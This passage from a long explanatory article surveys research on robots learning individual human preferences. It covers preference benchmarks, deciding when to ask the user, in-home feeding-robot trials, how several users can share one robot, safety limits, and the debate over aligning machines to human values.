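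Training on demonstrations of the preferences raised the satisfaction score to 82.5%. When Li and colleagues rearranged the scene but kept the same tasks and preferences, the score fell to 28.4%, mostly because the robot struggled to carry out the tasks and completed only 37.5% of them. On the tasks it did complete, the satisfaction score still averaged about 75%.

The test closest to an unstated preference replaced the request with a hint. For example, the robot was told that the mug had just come out of the microwave instead of being asked to pick it up by its handle. The trained robot scored 43% on such prompts, and a version also trained on ordinary tasks without preferences scored 70%, so these models can sometimes infer from the circumstances what a person would want. But most people would want the same thing with a hot mug, so a correct answer doesn't show that the robot learned anything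 about that person in particular.

Some preferences have no usual version that a model could learn from internet text. The text can teach it what a pen holder is, but not which one belongs to the user. In *Bring My Cup!* (2025), researchers asked π0 in simulation to pick up "my pen holder". It succeeded only 8.5% of the time on its own, and 60.3% of the time when other vision models helped direct it to the user's.

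*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to carry preferences over to new tasks. The model first learns from labelled demonstrations to follow a named preference and to recognise it in a demonstration. It can then label the demonstrations of a new task itself and learn from them. When the researchers shuffled these labels, the robot followed preferences poorly, so the gain came from matching each demonstration with the right preference. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot. The robot can choose only among preferences that already have a name.

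*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) gives vision-language models a personality profile and tests how well they predict preferences from it. A profile can narrow the guess to what similar people prefer, but someone whose traits suggest they would like help in the kitchen may still hate it.

Unusual preferences remain the least tested. Li and colleagues had 15 people rate the plausibility of the preferences in their benchmark, and the average was 8.35 out of 10, so the benchmark consists mostly of preferences that people found easy to believe. *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (2026), from MIT, where Hadfield-Menell now works, is meant to fill this gap with preferences that may contradict the typical one. Its examples include allergies, where serving the usual meal could put someone in hospital.

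### Does the robot ask when it is unsure?

A robot that can't tell whether its user is typical could ask, but the robots in LIBERO-PeRM had no way to do so. When the stated preference was incompatible with the task, they completed the task in 33% of runs, followed the preference in 29%, and did neither in the remaining 38%.

*AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, describes several ways to decide when a robot should ask for help. The simplest is to put examples of asking for help in a language model's prompt. Another is to ask whenever the model's two most likely answers are nearly tied. Both depend on the model's confidence being a reliable sign that it is right. Conformal prediction corrects for unreliable confidence by using past requests whose right answers are known.

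Suppose a robot is allowed to be wrong 10% of the time. In 90% of past requests, the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2, so the robot's designers set the cut-off at 0.2. When a user asks for something to drink from, the model gives the mug 0.6, the glass 0.3 and the bowl 0.1. The mug and the glass both pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the user wants. If the model had given the mug 0.85 and the glass 0.1, only the mug would have passed, and the robot would have fetched it without asking. An overconfident model often gives the right answer a low probability, which lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask more often.

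*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies this to a vision-language model that checks a robot's planned actions. When several actions would suit the request, the calibration penalises the model for leaving any of them out. This encourages the robot to ask about all the plausible options instead of guessing what the user meant.

However, the 90% guarantee is an average over requests like those in the calibration data, and it does not apply to each person. Suppose 95 out of 100 users want the mug and five want the glass, and all of them ask in the same words. A robot that always fetches the mug meets the guarantee without ever asking a question, because it is right 95% of the time, but it is wrong every time for the same five people. To guarantee 90% for each of those five, the designers would need past requests from each of them, and collecting these would use up some of the teaching time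 that the pretrained model was supposed to save.

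## How well do these results hold outside the laboratory?

Robots in homes and workplaces have adapted to people over days or weeks, but mostly by following what users told them or tracking how well users did at a task. The field studies offer little evidence that a robot can work out what someone wants from everyday behaviour and use that to serve them better.

Long studies are rare. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, 12 older adults each tried a mobile robot in one visit of about two and a half hours, which the researchers describe as longer than most studies of people using robots. They also warn that novelty may have affected people's opinions. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) points out that longer trials are hard to run because the robot has to work with little supervision and recover from its own failures.

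Four field studies come closest to testing robots that adapt to a person. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) and *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describe in-home robots that feed people who need help to eat. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (2019) covers a robot tutor. *Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace* (2024) covers a robot that led employees through positive psychology exercises.

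| Robot | Place and duration | People | What it adapted to | Researchers' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding robot, University of Washington | One home, 5 days, 10 meals | 1 | Settings the user chose in a menu | Set up the robot and monitored its software at each meal |
| Feeding robot, Cornell | Two homes, 5 days, 6 meals | 2 | Requests in words, gestures shown by example | Stepped in 18 times |
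| Tutor for autistic children | Homes, about a month | 17 | Each child's proficiency | The robot ran autonomously |
| Well-being coach | One workplace, 4 weekly sessions of about 10 minutes | 17 | The conversation with each employee | The robot ran autonomously |

### Ten meals in Washington, six from Cornell

The Washington user, a 43-year-old man with quadriplegia, chose each bite by selecting it in a picture of his plate. He used a menu to set where the arm waited, how close to his mouth it stopped and how fast it approached. The robot did learn as it went along, but about food, adjusting which of seven fork movements it used for each kind of bite.

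Users of the Cornell robot made requests such as "Feed me as fast as you can", and a language model turned these into changes to the robot's settings. One user, who can barely move their head, also taught the robot to wait until they held their mouth open, so that talking would not trigger the arm.

Neither robot tried to infer its user's preferences from behaviour, and the Washington trial shows how such inference could have gone wrong. The man had hoped to work while eating, but found that the robot took too much of his attention. He also said that if the researchers had not been there, he would have worked for half an hour between bites without feeling guilty about keeping people waiting. A robot that learned from those meals might have inferred that he disliked long breaks. Over the five days he also came to think that food deserved his attention more than finishing his work did, so evidence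 from the first meals was soon out of date.

In the Cornell trial, 17 of the 18 interventions dealt with hardware, the web interface or failed movements, and only one concerned personalisation. Before the home trial, the Washington team had six people eat one meal each on campus. Researchers intervened 24 times, between once and ten times per meal, and the users resolved another 47 mishaps themselves.

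In both projects, users mostly felt more in control and more independent than when a caregiver fed them. But eating with the robots was slow. On campus, a typical bite took between one and almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Comparing the robots with caregivers also doesn't show whether adapting to the user helped. Jenamani and colleagues did compare their robot with a version that had no personalisation. The personalised robot did better, but an occupational therapist took part in that test, not the two home users. All three home users were also co-authors who had helped to develop the robots, so newcomers might find the robots harder to use.

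A fixed menu seems too narrow. The Cornell team interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 kinds of requests for adjustments. By the team's own count, their robot can handle 36 of these and the Washington robot 17. Only two commercial feeding robots, Obi and Neater Eater, are still on sale. The Cornell and Washington teams both suggest that relying on fixed, programmed movements held such products back.

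### Staying for weeks

The children's tutor used reinforcement learning to adjust its feedback and the difficulty of its exercises. All 17 children, aged 3 to 7, improved at the skills it taught. However, a child who can manage harder exercises may not want them, so proficiency is not the same as preference. Children that age also learn a lot in a month anyway, so the improvement doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed.

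*VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) came closer to a test against fixed settings. It compared three robotic coaches: one that adapted to people's facial expressions and how long they spoke, a generic version, and one that followed a script. People rated both the adaptive and the generic coach above the scripted one. They felt understood by the adaptive coach, but much of its advantage over the scripted one may come from freer conversation rather than from anything it learned about them.

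In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, five women aged 85 to 90 kept a small talking robot at home for a year and a half. Four wanted to keep using it, although standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. An owner's wish to keep a robot is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what she needs.

Sometimes the researchers, rather than the robot, learn the user's preferences. In *Robots for Humanity in Home Deployment of Stretch RE2*, Kemp and Cakmak report three one-week sessions in the home of Henry and Jane Evans, where Henry steered a mobile robot remotely. The team revised the controls in response to his feedback. This worked for the Evanses, but few households can have a research team redesign their robot.

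### How much teaching can users manage?

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis to watch videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and give their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. Comparing every pair of options would have required 153 questions. Participants had answered 41 on average when the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes. At that pace, the full set would have taken almost two hours. Commenting freely in speech or writing took just over six minutes and tired them much less.

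This comparison makes preference queries look slower than they need to be, because a robot that chooses its questions doesn't need all 153. The 15 questions that Bıyık and colleagues used would have taken about 11 minutes at the same pace. A plain questionnaire took about four minutes, although participants found it more demanding, mentally and physically, than commenting freely.

The same paper gives an example of a preference that a simple weighted sum can't represent. A user may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet strongly dislike a fast, silent robot because it startles them. A sum with positive weights for speed and silence would give that robot the highest score.

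These findings all concern videos in which a hidden operator controlled the arm. A more realistic trial is under way at Georgia Tech. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for people who care for older adults to teach a pair of robot arms over up to three visits to a test home. The participants will have no background in robotics and will get automated feedback instead of live advice from an expert. On the last visit they will choose their own tasks. The paper has no results yet.

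### Several people, one robot

People disagree even about simple chores. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024), five older adults gave their preferences about tasks such as wiping a counter and making coffee. Their average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.23 means they agree about 62% of the time.

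When such people share a robot, learning each person's reward function doesn't settle whose preferences the robot should follow. Even the Washington man's robot affected his three caregivers. One caregiver said they would have to choose foods that he liked and that the robot could pick up. He expected them to prefer feeding him themselves if setting up the robot took too long, which he thought would be reasonable.

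One approach is to treat other people as part of the user's surroundings. *COMMET* (2025) gives a language model five earlier cases showing how a user wanted the robot to handle conflicts, such as another person giving it orders in the middle of a task. The model then picks the response that best fits the user, so the other person's wishes count only as far as the user cares about them.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, instead weigh the reasons each person gives. Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1. Other arguments then support or attack it:

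E = total strength of its supporters − total strength of its attackers

strength = base + (1 − base) × E² ÷ (1 + E²) if E is above 0

strength = base − base × E² ÷ (1 + E²) otherwise

Suppose a robot is guiding a patient through a fitness test and "take a break" has a base score of 0.5. The patient's argument that she is tired supports a break with a strength of 0.8. Her caregiver's argument that he needs the result today attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The difference, E, is 0.2, which raises the score only to 0.52. If the robot then sees her slowing down and counts this as another supporting argument, with a strength of 0.7, E becomes 0.9 and the score rises to 0.72.

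Both people can see which argument decided the outcome, which is much harder with a neural network. But somebody has to choose the base scores, and that choice largely determines whose reasons matter. Civit and colleagues show that changing the scores can change the outcome. Their case study of a caregiver and a care recipient shows how the calculation behaves, but not whether two people in a real dispute would accept the result.

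### A different person in the evening

The Washington man liked eating with the robot at dinner, when he had time to enjoy it. At breakfast and during snacks he felt he should be working, and the robot was too slow. People in the Cornell interviews said their preferred way of controlling a robot depends on their energy that day and would change as their illness progressed.

A robot that ignores such conditions can misjudge the user's preference at every meal. Suppose a user chooses the slower of two speeds 90% of the time in the evening and 10% of the time in the morning. If the user eats equally often at both times, the robot sees each speed chosen half the time. The noisily rational model then fits best when speed has a weight of zero, so the robot treats the user as indifferent to speed. Adding the time of day as a feature solves this but doubles the number of situations the robot has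 to learn about. Five such conditions, including pain, tiredness and company, produce 32 situations.

Researchers have built some of these conditions into robots. *Personalized Behaviour Models*, a 2022 survey, lists one system that accounted for the time of day, noise and brightness, and another that used the user's health and satisfaction. Neither had been shown to run for more than a week, which gives a robot only seven evenings to learn from and may not include a day when the user is ill.

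The Cornell users could tell the robot when they wanted something different, so it didn't have to learn from rare situations. But people don't always know in advance what will suit them. For a social dinner, one user set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing, then spent the meal watching the countdown while trying to keep up with the conversation.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

A robot can't learn by trial and error how to avoid choking somebody. Showing that a serious accident is rare also takes a very large number of safe attempts. In the Cornell trial, the robot made 76 attempts to bring food to a user's mouth. Even if none caused an injury, that is too few to rule out an injury rate of almost 4% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without an injury, or roughly 2,000 meals.

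The feeding robots therefore had limits that learning could not change. The language model in the Cornell system could make only certain kinds of edits to the robot's behaviour, and the software checked each edit for safety. The fork holder would snap under too much force. While approaching the face, the Washington arm stopped if it met more than 1 newton of force, about the weight of a small apple. Even so, when poor lighting made face detection unreliable, the user did not want the arm near his eyes and steered it himself.

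People can catch some mistakes in a rehearsal. Users of the Cornell robot could test a new gesture with no utensil in the gripper, and Moorman and colleagues plan to show care providers an augmented-reality preview of what the robot has learned before the real arm moves. But a rehearsal helps only if the person notices the problem. When one Cornell user asked to confirm sips with a button, the language model applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper as well. The user found out by asking the robot about its settings and needed several more requests to correct them. This mistake was harmless, but a similar misunderstanding about a medicine might cause harm.

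Shankar and colleagues had a second language model check the first one's rules for structural faults, such as a branch that led nowhere. It did not check whether the rules made clinical sense. Occupational therapists judged that separately and found the rules safe. None of these trials measured how often a learned preference would lead to an irreversible mistake, and they had too few users to do so.

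### From table manners to values

Russell's proposal goes well beyond meals. He wants machines to learn from human behaviour what people care about in general. The writer Brian Christian is optimistic about this. People have taught a robot to do backflips by picking the better of two clips, and he can imagine using the same method to teach helpfulness or kindness.

In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that ethical notions are much more complex and dependent on context than anything machines have learned through inverse reinforcement learning. For example, she says, we want machines to be truthful, but we may also want them to withhold the truth to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep a person safe.

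The noisily rational model shows why this is hard. Suppose a robot watches somebody who tells the truth in nine conversations out of ten. With β = 1 and truthfulness as the only feature, the robot infers that telling the truth is worth about 2.2 units (ln 9) more than lying. If the one lie was to a violent man asking where his wife had gone, this value is wrong for conversations with him and probably too low for conversations with everybody else. A designer could add a feature for dangerous listeners, but Mitchell argues that there are countless exceptions like this and that many are hard to put into words.

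Pretrained language models weaken the objection because they supply many concepts, so engineers don't have to list them. Mitchell herself considers a grasp of humanlike concepts the essential first step. That step is not enough, though. In LIBERO-PeRM, the robots did their tasks but mostly ignored the preferences added in words.

She also doubts that anyone can supply an intelligent machine with goals from outside. In people, intelligence is tied to goals, values and culture, so she expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its own goals through its upbringing. This objection is more speculative, because it draws on human psychology and machines may not be like us. The Minecraft assistant pursued a goal that researchers had given it, though it was far from generally intelligent.

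Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would object to this approach even if robots learned preferences perfectly. They reject the idea that a machine should satisfy a person's preferences as fully as possible, or people's combined preferences if it serves many. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, that some values may not be comparable on a single scale, and that rational choice theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose instead that the people a system affects should negotiate standards suited to its social role, and that the system should be aligned with those. For a feeding robot, such standards might limit how much work it makes for caregivers, whatever its user prefers.

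Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* gives one of several possible replies from Russell's side, which is that the goal was never to give machines moral values for resolving dilemmas. A dilemma has good arguments on both sides, and a machine could get most dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe, whereas human survival is not a dilemma. This is a fair answer if the aim is to prevent disaster, but it offers little to someone who wants a household robot to be kind.

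Another reply is that "preferences" can cover everything a person cares about, including honesty, fairness and the welfare of caregivers. The Washington man's willingness to take three times as long over a meal he controls would then be one more preference, with a high weight on independence. But the broader the term, the less the experiments with mugs and cups show about whether a machine could learn everything it covers. Russell's side can also argue that standards people negotiate and write down may be just as incomplete as a hand-written reward function. For example, the car that stopped for a plastic bag was following a sensible standard.

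The hardest cases are those in which the machine changes what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences have several layers and form partly through interaction, so it is unclear which layer a machine should follow. Russell's side can answer that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy for a tutor to change her taste by lending her books, but not for a recommender system to do it by hiding the alternatives. By that standard, Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories looks unacceptable, unlike the Washington man's change of mind about food.

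This doesn't remove the conflict entirely, since Bob might approve of his conversion afterwards. But people who disagree about conspiracy theories may still agree that nobody should be converted without noticing, so agreement could be easier to find at this level. It is harder to find evidence of what people want. A push on a robot's arm can show that somebody wants the mug lower, but very little in everyday behaviour shows how people are willing to be influenced. A robot would have to ask them, and many have never thought about it.
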